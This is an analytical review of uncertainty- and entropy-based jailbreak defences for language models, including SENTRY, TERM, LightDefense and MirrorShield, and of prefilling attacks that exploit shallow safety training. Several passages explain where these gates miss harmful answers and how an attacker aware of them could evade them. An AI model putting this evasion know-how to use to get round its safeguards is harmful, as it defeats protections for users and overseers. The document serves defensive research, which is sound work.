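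Training makes an answer more probable if its standardised reward *Â_i* is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the four answers have entropies of 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the standardised rewards are about +1.13, +0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. If the first two answers are refusals and the others are harmful, the model learns to refuse. Another term in the objective penalises large changes from the model's original behaviour.

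The method needs no labels because it assumes that the most confident answer is usually the safe one. That assumption seems to hold for the models tested. Averaged over 20 published attack methods, training raised the share of attempts that Llama-3.1-8B resisted from 84.3% to 99.1%, and the share that Qwen2.5-7B resisted from 82.8% to 99.9%. When Shen and colleagues reversed the reward so that it favoured uncertainty, Llama-3.1-8B's figure fell to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%, so the improvement comes from rewarding confidence. The trained models resisted fewer attempts when the attacks were optimised directly against them. Against one search method, the Qwen models resisted only 71% to 89% of attempts.

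This kind of training could help or hurt an uncertainty gate. The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is a refusal. If all four answers to a prompt are harmful, with entropies of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, training makes the model more likely to write the first two. On prompts where the model never refuses, the method could therefore produce the confident harmful outputs that a gate misses.

Training also lowers the entropy of the model's answers overall, so a threshold set before training will be too high afterwards. A designer can correct this by recalibrating the threshold on new answers, but that helps only if the remaining harmful answers are still less certain than ordinary ones. Shen and colleagues track the entropy of all responses together, so the certainty of the remaining harmful answers is unknown. These answers are rare, making up about 1% of attempts or less in the main test,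 but they are the cases where a second safeguard would be useful.

Training for longer with this method also made the models increasingly cautious, and they sometimes refused harmless questions. Their mathematics scores rose at first and then declined. Shen and colleagues therefore stop training after 30 steps.

A model's entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that used confidence as a reward to improve models' mathematics and coding. Anyone who adds an uncertainty gate to a model trained this way would need to measure its entropy on harmful and ordinary answers again.

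### Trends inside the model

A gate normally uses the probabilities from a model's last layer. *What Intermediate Layers Know* also examines earlier layers with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final conversion step to an intermediate state. This gives provisional next-token probabilities, from which a program can compute entropy.

The study covers three models and scores prompts by the level or trend of this entropy. Its main trend measure, *monotonicity*, is the share of token-to-token steps where entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. The study reports results as *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

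| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, about 69% of the way through the layers | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Monotonicity, same layers | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Average entropy, last layer tested | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |
| Monotonicity, about 69%, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

The first three rows average over six pairings of harmful and harmless prompt sets. Average entropy is weaker than trends at the intermediate layers, but it separates the prompts well at the last layer in Llama and Qwen. This is more favorable to a simple gate than the paper's emphasis on trends might suggest. The source of the last-layer figures gives every measure a value above 0.5, apparently regardless of which group scores higher, so the figures show that the two groups differ but not which one is more uncertain.

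In the fourth row, the harmless prompts come from a set written to resemble harmful requests, and Llama's AUROC falls from 0.941 to 0.348. A value below 0.5 means that the harmless prompts usually look more suspicious than the harmful ones. Against one collection of harmful prompts, Llama's AUROC is 0.090.

Some of the labels are questionable. For example, one prompt labelled harmless asks for something close to a phishing email. But doubtful labels would tend to move the result towards 0.5, so they can't easily explain a reversal. The paper attributes the trend to how a prompt is built and worded, rather than to whether it is harmful. Both kinds of harmless prompt, routine and borderline, are realistic. A chatbot receives far more routine requests, so the high figures may be closer to everyday performance, but nurses, novelists and security staff often ask borderline questions.

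The typical trend also differs between models, downward in Llama and Qwen but upward in Gemma, so the study sets the direction for each model from held-out data. A detector with the wrong direction would do worse than chance, with Llama's score falling from 0.941 to about 0.06. According to the paper, further training might shift a model's direction, so a developer may have to estimate it again after an update.

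The study did not check whether any prompt got a harmful answer. One of its three collections of harmful prompts consists mainly of direct requests, which a safety-trained model would usually refuse. A score that separates such requests from small talk might be useful for screening, but it is not evidence of how uncertain a model is when it complies.

### Larger models

The models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, except for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and most date from 2023 or 2024. No one appears to have published measurements of token entropy in harmful answers from current large models. One reason is that an exact calculation requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and researchers lack access to these probabilities for closed models. Researchers with enough hardware could measure token entropy in large open-weight models.

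The existing figures give little basis for extrapolation. Steindl and colleagues found lower scores for the larger Llama 2 model on every prompt, which suggests that a threshold from a small model would be too high for a big one. But the convoluted wording multiplied the larger model's scores by 2.7 to 3.6 and the smaller one's by 2.1 to 3.3, so a gate recalibrated for the larger model might have worked at least as well. In Shen and colleagues' data, the gap between refusals and harmful answers grows with model size in the Llama models, from 0.490 to 0.684, but shrinks in the Qwen models, from 0.502 to 0.365.

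## Benchmark tests: uncertainty-triggered defences against known attacks

Successful jailbreaks often raise a model's uncertainty at the start of its answer, and several research groups have built defences that use such signals. They tested these defences mostly against published attacks, and most report large improvements. Some of their papers also include harmful answers that the signal missed, even though no one had tried to evade it.

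### SENTRY: ten tokens and one threshold

SENTRY, a detector from Rubenbauer and colleagues, is one of the simplest published uncertainty gates. It works in five steps.

1. The model writes the first ten tokens of its answer, always taking the most probable token.
2. A program computes the surprise of each token, −ln *p*.
3. The program deletes each token in turn and measures how similar the shortened sentence is to the original. A similarity of 0.9 gives the token an importance of 0.1.
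4. It scales the importances so that they add up to 1 and uses them as weights in an average of the surprises.
5. It flags the prompt if this average exceeds the 75th percentile of the scores for harmless prompts.

With *r_i* for the importance of token *i*, the score is

$$s = \sum_i w_i\,(-\ln p_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}.$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens with surprises of 0.02, 0.10 and 2.30. If the third token carries 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, the score is 1.40. If the third is a filler word with 10% of the weight and the others carry 45% each, the score is 0.28. The weighting therefore discounts uncertainty about words that hardly affect the meaning.

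The main test used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks, which were harmful requests disguised using an existing collection. The table gives the average score of the middle half of each group. The percentages show the share of harmful requests that the model answered, judged by a search for refusal phrases. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that were harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful answers that the gate flagged.

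| Model | Harmless prompts | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 (0%) | 0.42 (94%) | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 (0%) | 0.44 (100%) | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 (6%) | 1.22 (100%) | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 (0%) | 0.74 (94%) | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 (62%) | 0.59 (100%) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
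| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 (94%) | 0.81 (100%) | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 (86%) | 0.16 (96%) | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 (0%) | 0.09 (0%) | – | – |

On the four Llama chat models, the gate caught nearly every jailbreak. For Llama 3 8B, it flagged all 50 jailbreaks, and its precision of 0.72 implies about 19 false alarms among the other 100 answers. Most of these false alarms come from harmless prompts, because the threshold is set to flag a quarter of them.

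The precision of 0.72 also depends on the test's mix of prompts, a third of which are attacks. In the earlier example of a service with 10 harmful answers among 10,000 a day, this gate would flag about 2,500 harmless answers to catch those 10, and its precision would be 0.004. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each flag led to a refusal, but might be acceptable if a flag only sent the answer to a second checker.

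The threshold may also be too low for everyday use. Rubenbauer and colleagues checked their original 50 harmless prompts by scoring Llama 3 8B's answers to about 2,000 prompts from a public collection, and concluded that the 50 generalise fairly well. However, the middle half of the harmless scores ran from 0.13 to 0.34 in the larger set, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 in the original 50. A threshold of 0.21 would probably flag more than half of the larger set. Raising it to 0.34 would restore the 25% false alarm rate, but the lower quartile of the jailbreak scores is 0.33, so the gate would then miss at least a quarter of the jailbreaks instead of none. Part of the difference between the two sets may be due to harmful requests in the larger one, because the study counted a prompt as harmless if the model didn't refuse it.

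### Vicuna: confident answers that nobody aimed for

Rubenbauer and colleagues chose the disguise because it worked best on Llama 3 8B, and nobody designed it to keep any model confident. Yet Vicuna 13B had a lower uncertainty score on the jailbreaks than on harmless prompts (0.16 against 0.19), and 96% of the attacks on it succeeded.

Three quarters of Vicuna's jailbreak scores were at or below 0.24, and its threshold was 0.26, so at most about a quarter of the jailbreaks triggered the gate. The recall in the table is slightly higher (0.33), apparently because it also counts plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered. A quarter of the jailbreak scores were 0.03 or less, which corresponds to an average token probability of about 97% or more.

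Two things could make this result look worse than it was. Vicuna has no standard refusal phrase, so the search probably counted some refusals as successful attacks. Some attacks also make a model open with a set phrase, which would be easy to predict and could fill much of the ten tokens that SENTRY measures. The harmful answer still gets through in that case because SENTRY stops there, but a gate that kept measuring might catch it later.

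The results were similar for plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Mistral answered 62% of them with an average score of 0.14, barely above its 0.12 for harmless prompts. The DeepSeek model answered 94% with an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.12 for harmless prompts. However, it usually reasons before it answers, so its first ten tokens give little indication of whether it will refuse.

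Rubenbauer and colleagues reply that testing SENTRY on models without safety training is not meaningful, because the method relies on a by-product of that training and is meant only as an extra layer for models that already have it. This is reasonable as advice to developers, since the lack of safety training matters more than the choice of threshold when a model answers 86% of plain harmful requests.

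The reply is less convincing as an explanation of the Vicuna result. Mistral and the DeepSeek model also answered most plain harmful requests, but the jailbreaks raised their scores about fivefold or more, so weak safety training can't fully explain the result. Perhaps the disguise, a long and garbled text, raises most models' uncertainty about how to begin, whatever request it contains. The study could have tested this by putting harmless requests in the same disguise, but it used only plain harmless prompts. If the disguise is responsible, an attack in ordinary prose might raise the score much less.

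Falcon3 confidently refused all 50 jailbreaks, with a score of 0.09. The gate correctly did not trigger, but this result doesn't show how it would handle a successful attack. In a larger test with 200 prompts of each kind, Falcon3's F1 score on successful jailbreaks was only 0.35, compared with 0.59 for Vicuna and 0.77 to 0.82 for the Llama models. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.)

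Combining SENTRY with Llama Guard, a small model trained to recognise harmful text, is a possible remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. When both read the same ten tokens in the main test, Llama Guard caught 85% of Vicuna's harmful answers and SENTRY caught 33%. On Llama 3 8B, Llama Guard caught 50% and SENTRY 100%, which suggests that the two could complement each other. However, Llama Guard's advantage on Vicuna disappeared in the larger test, where its F1 score was 0.51.

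The study's successes also depend on its stated assumption that attackers will not optimise against entropy. Rubenbauer and colleagues add that someone who understands the detector could write prompts that minimise the signal. They suggest combining this signal with other signs of an attack.

### TERM: attention measured against the prompt

TERM, the method of Dang and colleagues, uses attention entropy and changes the model's computations instead of refusing. It works at one layer of the model. While the model reads the prompt, a program records the average attention entropy *H*_base over the last few tokens. At each step *t* of the answer, it computes the same average *H_t* over the most recent tokens and takes the difference, less a small margin *δ*:

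$$\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta.$$

The program divides this by √*v_t*, the typical size of recent differences, so that the same settings can suit models whose attention varies by different amounts. It then converts the result into an activation between 0 and 1, smooths that over time, and turns the smoothed signal *C_t* into a multiplier *ω_t*:

$$\eta_t = \sigma\!\left(\kappa\left(\frac{\Delta H_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} - \tau\right)\right), \quad C_t = \rho\, C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t, \quad \omega_t = \mathrm{clip}(1 - \beta C_t,\, -1,\, 1).$$

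Here *σ* is an S-shaped function, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the model's internal state, and TERM multiplies this update by *ω_t* for the most recent tokens. A value of 1 leaves the update unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it.

The design allows a graded response, but with the settings that Dang and colleagues use (*κ* = 20, *τ* = 0.3, *ρ* = 0.5, *β* = 9) it acts almost like a switch. Suppose *C* is 0 and one step gives an activation near 1. Then *C* rises to about 0.5, and the multiplier becomes about 1 − 9 × 0.5 = −3.5, which the program clips to −1. A single clear rise in activation therefore reverses the update completely. If the activation then drops to 0, *C* halves at each step, and the multiplier over the next three steps is about −1, −0.13 and 0.44.

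Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven published attacks and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table shows the share of attacks blocked and the share of harmless requests refused, without a defence and with TERM.

| Model | Attacks blocked, no defence | Attacks blocked, TERM | Harmless refused, no defence | Harmless refused, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.14% | 97.00% | 5.60% | 1.43% |
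| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.43% | 98.43% | 5.00% | 0.60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.29% | 89.29% | 13.73% | 6.77% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.71% | 63.29% | 8.67% | 11.74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.71% | 68.43% | 4.74% | 3.97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.71% | 79.14% | 2.87% | 7.40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.00% | 84.57% | 1.97% | 2.50% |

In the headline results, shown in the first three rows, TERM blocked far more attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. It also beat all seven rival defences in the main comparison on both counts. The gains in the last four rows were much smaller. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because in trials on Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer, window sizes and strength gave the best or joint-best balance on some of the same benchmarks.

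The intervention also lets through some attacks that the model would otherwise block. On Qwen3-14B, it blocked 15.85% of attack prompts that had succeeded before, but another 8.62% that the model had previously blocked now succeeded. Dang and colleagues found this effect to some extent in all five models they checked. An attacker who finds the prompts that succeed only with the intervention benefits from the defence.

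To see which parts matter, Dang and colleagues removed them one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.00% | 1.43% |
| No scaling by the typical difference | 40.86% | 4.63% |
| No reversal (multiplier stays at 0 or above) | 41.71% | 3.30% |
| No prompt baseline | 93.71% | 77.83% |
| No smoothing over time | 94.00% | 83.40% |

Without reversal, TERM blocks hardly more than the undefended model's 38.14%. Without the baseline or the smoothing, it still blocks attacks but also refuses most harmless requests. The baseline result fits Dang and colleagues' warning that the absolute level of attention entropy is unreliable, as do their measurements across ten models. At the best layers, attention entropy separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems almost perfectly, but at many layers it performed near or below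 chance at separating harmful requests from ordinary harmless instructions.

### Is the trigger what makes TERM work?

Dang and colleagues also compared several signals as simple alarms with the intervention switched off. They used 650 jailbreak prompts and 550 harmless ones on each of three models, and set each alarm so that at most 5% of the harmless answers in the calibration data would trigger it. Within 32 steps, an alarm on attention entropy flagged 75.1% of the jailbreak prompts, while one on next-token entropy, the signal an ordinary uncertainty gate uses, flagged 16.0%.

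Some of the jailbreak prompts failed anyway, and an alarm should not go off when the model confidently refuses. Across the three models, about 63% of attacks succeeded without a defence. If the rate was similar here, the alarm on next-token entropy caught only about a quarter of the successful attacks (16 out of 63), even if it never went off for a failed one.

The 16% detection rate is far below SENTRY's rates, as expected. SENTRY allows 25% false alarms, and its harmless prompts don't resemble harmful ones. The alarms in this comparison also use the highest uncertainty value in the answer, whereas SENTRY uses an average. Nearly every answer contains at least one word that could easily have been different, so the threshold has to be very high to avoid flagging harmless answers. Using an average might have raised the detection rate above 16%.

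TERM's accumulated signal flagged almost no jailbreak prompts in its original direction, where a higher value means more intervention. When the researchers used the calibration data to choose the direction, it flagged 77.3%. The signal tested as an alarm differs slightly from the one used in the defence, but the result suggests that TERM's signal is usually no higher for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts.

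If so, much of TERM's selectivity must come from what the intervention does rather than when it acts. Other measurements in the paper support this. Steps with similar values of *C_t* could move the model's internal state either towards refusal or away from it. On average, the intervention moved a set of jailbreaks towards refusal and harmless prompts away from it. Perhaps reversing one layer's update disrupts compliance with a jailbreak more than it disrupts an ordinary answer. The high blocking rates would then be evidence that the defence works, but only weak evidence that uncertainty identifies attacks.

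All seven attacks used fixed prompts, so every defence tested on a given model faced the same ones. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

### A reversed gate, a two-sided gate and a classifier

The safeguard in *LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) acts when uncertainty is low, which reverses the usual assumption. The method varies the prompt slightly, collects the model's answers and defines uncertainty as 1 minus the average similarity between them. Over a range of queries, this score had a correlation of −0.86 with a toxicity service's rating of how harmful each query was, so more harmful queries tended to get more consistent answers.

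If the uncertainty *U* is above 0.6, the method does nothing. Otherwise it shifts the probabilities of the first three tokens towards words typical of refusals, with a strength of 4*e*^(0.6 − *U*). The strength jumps from 0 to 4 as *U* falls to 0.6 and reaches about 7.3 when all the answers agree. In the main test, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 4% on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model and from 12% to 0% on Llama 2. The trigger also prevented many unnecessary refusals. Vicuna still answered 96.2% of harmless prompts with it, compared with 62.2% when the strength was fixed for every prompt.

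*LightDefense* measures agreement between whole answers, while SENTRY measures surprise at individual tokens, so the *LightDefense* correlation does not establish that models are confident when they write harmful text. Refusals vary little with the wording of the request, whereas an open-ended harmless question can have many good answers. The correlation may therefore partly reflect consistent refusals of harmful queries. Even so, the two published defences both have good benchmark results and treat opposite ends of an uncertainty scale as dangerous. The safety reminders of Kim and colleagues are closer to *LightDefense* because they also start at low entropy.

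One of the five attacks Yang and colleagues tested was an automated search for suffixes. They call it adaptive, but it wasn't in the sense used here, because they generated the attack prompts against the target models without the defence. An attacker who knew about *LightDefense* would look for prompts whose answers vary a lot, and the study doesn't test how hard those are to find.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MirrorShield*, compare each prompt with harmless "mirrors", which are texts of the same length and grammatical structure that a separate model writes. With *H*(*p*) for the attention entropy of the prompt and *H*(*l*₁) and *H*(*l*₂) for those of two mirrors, the score is

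$$\mathrm{RIU} = \frac{|H(l_1) - H(l_2)|}{|H(p) - H(l_1)|}.$$

A harmless prompt should differ from a mirror about as much as the mirrors differ from each other, which gives a score near 1. If the mirrors differ by 0.10 and the prompt differs from the first mirror by 0.40, the score is 0.25. When the score is below a threshold of about 0.8, the system simplifies the prompt and questions the model about it until the score is high enough.

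Because this gate uses absolute values, it triggers on unusually low attention entropy as readily as on unusually high entropy. An attacker therefore couldn't get past it by lowering the entropy as far as possible. They would have to match the mirrors, which is harder if they can't see them.

The average success rate of ten existing attacks fell from 73.4% to 3.6% on Vicuna and from 31.5% to 0.6% on Llama 2. Accuracy on 200 prompts depended on the threshold, peaking at 97% with a threshold of 0.80 and falling to 75% at 0.90. Pu and colleagues warn that subtle manipulations may leave no trace in attention patterns. In a later version, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the method an "adaptive defense" because it adjusts to each prompt, but they still test it only against existing attacks.

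*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* replaces the threshold with a trained classifier. The classifier uses the probabilities of the 50 most likely candidates for each of the first five tokens of the answer. It learns from examples which patterns indicate an attack, and the system withholds the answer if the classifier detects one. The paper reports high detection rates with few harmless prompts misclassified. It also reports that the method remains useful on closed models that reveal only some of their probabilities.

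A classifier of this kind can learn to detect attacks that make a model uncertain as well as attacks that make it unusually confident, as happened with Vicuna. But it needs training examples of each pattern. For Llama 2, the training set contained 200 successful attacks of two kinds, and the test set contained 1,100 more of the same two kinds. Good results on that test set show that the classifier recognises new instances of familiar attacks.

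### How much a fixed test can establish

A test can include many prompts but few kinds of attack. The 50 jailbreaks in SENTRY's main test of Llama 3 8B all use the same disguise and differ only in the request inside it. If they were 50 independent attacks, catching all of them would suggest, with 95% confidence, a true miss rate below about 6%. Because they share one disguise, that figure applies at best to other requests that use it. TERM's 650 prompts are more varied, but they represent only seven families of attack.

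The choice of attack families can decide a benchmark's result. In Pu and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, a perplexity filter stopped every attack from the one method that adds nonsense suffixes and made no difference to the other nine methods. The filter would have scored perfectly on a benchmark with only nonsense-suffix attacks. Averaged over all ten methods, it lowered the attack success rate only from 73.4% to 64.5%.

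The way the attack was chosen also puts the attacker at a disadvantage in these tests. Before testing SENTRY, Rubenbauer and colleagues tried nine disguises on Llama 3 8B without a defence and kept the most successful, which worked 47 times out of 50. Two others worked 38 and 39 times. Someone trying to get past the gate would accept that lower success rate if the model stayed confident, but the paper gives no uncertainty scores for either disguise.

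Good results against fixed attacks are still useful, both because many people copy published jailbreaks and because such results can rule out the simplest kinds of evasion. SENTRY caught all 50 attacks on Llama 3 8B, and three quarters of them scored 0.33 or more against a threshold of 0.21. Repeating the same attack with different requests would therefore be a poor strategy, and the attacker would need a different kind of attack. Nobody in these studies tried to build one, so the studies don't show how difficult that would be.

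Failures against fixed attacks are easier to interpret because the attacker needs no skill and no knowledge of the defence. At most about a quarter of the jailbreaks on Vicuna triggered SENTRY. An attack that hides the request inside a nested scenario still succeeded 66% of the time on Qwen3-32B with TERM in place.

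## Prefilling experiments: what happens once an answer has begun

SENTRY evaluates an answer by its first ten tokens, and several other defences also check only the opening. In a prefilling experiment, the researcher supplies the opening tokens and records how the model continues. Such experiments are a good way to find out how much the opening determines the rest of the answer, and what a gate misses if it checks nothing else.

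### How an opening steers the rest

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, whether or not it wrote that text itself. After *k* supplied tokens, its first free choice is

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_k),$$

where *x* is the request and the tokens with hats are the supplied ones. In most of the text a model learns from, an answer that opens by agreeing goes on to deliver. A refusal is therefore less likely after such an opening than before it.

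Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested whether prefilling exploits a weakness specific to safety training or the way language models work in general. On a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, prefilling a short affirmative opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then blocked the model's attention to the opening while it wrote the next few tokens. Refusals rose to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other text. The base version of the model has had no safety training and so has no refusals to restore, but the same block cut its share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The opening therefore seems to work mostly because language models tend to continue the text they are given.

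The subject of the opening matters as well as its tone. When Kwon supplied an affirmative opening about a harmless subject, none of the continuations contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% after the original opening. Refusals fell somewhat less in larger models, from 98% to 24% at 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% at 14 billion.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

The idea that safety training acts mainly on the opening of an answer comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. They then started base models' answers with similar phrases. This cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama base model, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4%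 to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the Gemma base model. So a model with no safety training behaves fairly safely once its answer has started as a refusal, and training could produce most of the safe behaviour by changing only the first few tokens.

To see whether training does this, Qi and colleagues ran chat models and their base versions over the same harmful answers and compared the two sets of next-token probabilities at each position. Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

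$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v)\, \ln \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}.$$

Suppose the chat model assigns a probability of 0.98 to a refusal and 0.02 to a compliant opening, while the base model assigns them 0.30 and 0.70. The divergence is about 1.09 nats, and it would be 0 if the two models assigned the same probabilities. In both the Llama and the Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

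Qi and colleagues prefilled chat models' answers with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. As they fixed more tokens, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

They attribute this to how models are trained. People who write example refusals don't write answers that start out harmful and then switch to refusing. During reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces harmful openings, so it is rarely penalized for them.

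Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why training changes later tokens less. When a model trains on an example text, the push on each correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, *p* might be 0.02 and the push 0.98. Once the refusal is under way, even a base model can predict much of the rest, so the push shrinks. Their theorem assumes that *p* gets close to 1, but in their measurements it levels off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The argument therefore doesn't explain why training would leave later tokens almost unchanged.

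Later work broadly supports the finding. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens that a base model favours more than its safety-trained version does. In harmful contexts, the count is 45 at the first three positions and still 35 from the sixteenth onwards, so the difference fades more gradually than the phrase "a few tokens deep" suggests. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that prefilling still works against all the major families of open-weight models.

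Different training reduces this weakness, though. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that start with harmful text and then turn to a refusal, a method introduced by Qi and colleagues. With 25 supplied tokens, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% after training on ordinary refusals. With 100 supplied tokens, the rates were 20.9% and 84.3%. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained two open models to answer a prefilled request as they would answer the same request without the prefill. Prefilling then no longer increased how often the models complied with harmful requests, at least for openings made in the same way as those used in training. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before answering, and its divergence from the untrained model peaks around the decision that follows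 the assessment. *J-Anchor* (2026) and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also describe defences that reduce the effect of prefilling.

Some recent models also abandon the position in prefilled text without any special defence. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, supplied text that argued against a model's usual preference on trivial questions, such as which kind of video game it would choose. When this text was supplied as the start of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the position in 48.6% of cases. The requests weren't harmful, so the figure can't be used to predict how often the model would return to a refusal, but it shows that the model doesn't always keep to the position it was given.

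### Where the gate reads

Prefilling is a particular problem for a gate that scores the model's first choice of token. The model computes the probabilities for that token from the prompt alone, so, as Kwon points out, its internal state at that point is the same with or without the prefill. The gate therefore gets the same reading as it would before an ordinary refusal, which is usually a very confident one. In a demonstration in *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for building and studying chatbots, the model gave the word "I", a common start to a refusal, an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the likeliest first token averaged only 0.26. This fits the very low first-token entropy that Kim and Kim measured in models trained on stock refusals. The gate doesn't trigger because the model appears confident, but the expected refusal never appears because the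 answer starts with the supplied words.

What the gate measures is as much a problem as where it reads. Kwon trained a small classifier to estimate, from the model's internal state at the same position, whether the request was harmful. It flagged every harmful request in the main test, with no false alarms on easy harmless prompts. Its average score fell from 0.97 to 0.49 on unsafe requests worded in a different style, so it wasn't a general detector of harm. But prefilling couldn't affect it, and it didn't treat a confident refusal as a sign of safety.

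A gate could also score the supplied tokens, but it would then matter whether it measured entropy or surprise. The two agree on average when a model samples its own text, but they need not agree on text from outside. If a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.98 and compliance 0.02, and someone supplies the compliant token, the surprise is about forty times the entropy. A gate based on surprise could then trigger when one based on entropy would not.

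Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way. Qi and colleagues measured how unlikely each token of 100 harmful answers was under Llama-2-7B-Chat, and found that the first few tokens were substantially less likely than later ones. A perplexity check on supplied openings might therefore catch crude prefills.

A detector that flags prefills the model was unlikely to generate itself would probably also flag many legitimate ones. Anthropic's 2025 developer guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling to skip preambles and enforce formats such as JSON. Developers use prefills when the model would otherwise have started differently, so harmless prefills can also be text it was unlikely to generate.

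The remaining option is to start measuring uncertainty at the first token the model chooses freely. This is easy for a service that accepts prefilled answers, because it can detect where the supplied text ends. The gate should probably concentrate on the tokens just after that point. In Kwon's experiment, blocking attention to the supplied words restored some refusals only when it happened early in the continuation. Blocking it later left refusals at 4%, close to the rate without blocking. If uncertainty rises at all, it most likely does so early, and an average over the whole answer could hide the rise. For example, if the first 5 free tokens have an entropy of 2.0 nats and the next 295 have 0.4, the average is 0.43 nats, almost the same as for an answer with no rise.

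Where a gate takes its reading also matters for reasoning models, even without prefilling. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds that when such models start reasoning about a harmful request, words of agreement move up the ranking in the last layers and refusal words move down, whether the model eventually refuses or produces harmful instructions. A gate that reads only the start of the reasoning would therefore give little indication of whether the model will refuse.

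### Does the model continue with confidence?

The experiments firmly establish that prefilling makes harmful continuations more likely. They don't show that those continuations have low entropy, because a model can be almost certain to comply and still have many ways to word each sentence. No published study appears to have recorded token entropy while a safety-trained model wrote a harmful continuation after a prefill, and results from the most closely related measurements are mixed.

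The argument that entropy is low later in an answer starts from Qi and colleagues' comparison of chat and base models. If a chat model's later token probabilities are close to its base model's, its entropy on the same text should be too. Lyu and colleagues measured how well two Llama base models predict a written refusal and a written harmful answer to each of 256 harmful requests. For both kinds of answer, the average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. This counts against a gate, which depends on harmful answers staying less predictable.

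However, the probability of the next token does not determine the entropy. When that probability is 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats if a single other token has the rest, but about 3.0 nats if a hundred others share it equally. The texts also came from a fixed dataset, and a model's own continuation may well be more predictable to it because it tends to pick tokens it considers likely.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the *branching factor*, which is roughly the number of options a model has at each step, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy. Giving a base model a short opening in the style of a chat model made its branching factor drop quickly. We would expect this drop if an opening settles what kind of document follows, though the result doesn't concern harmful text.

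The best evidence on the other side comes from *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), which measured entropy after a prefill on everyday topics. For example, the researchers asked a chat model to pick any food and describe it, but supplied an opening about haggis. For comparison, they put the same opening after a request to describe haggis. Average entropy over tokens 6 to 300 of the answer was higher after the open-ended request in all eight such pairs. G. and Lindsey explain this by showing that chat models usually settle on a topic before writing the first token, so the opening disrupts a plan. In the base model, which has no such plan, the opening lowered the entropy instead.

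A compliant opening to a harmful request conflicts with the model's plan to refuse, which is arguably a bigger disruption than a change of dish. If so, entropy should rise and a gate could detect it. But if safety training hardly affects later tokens, the model may behave more like its base version, and entropy should fall. Both arguments are reasonable, and deciding between them requires measuring entropy on harmful continuations.

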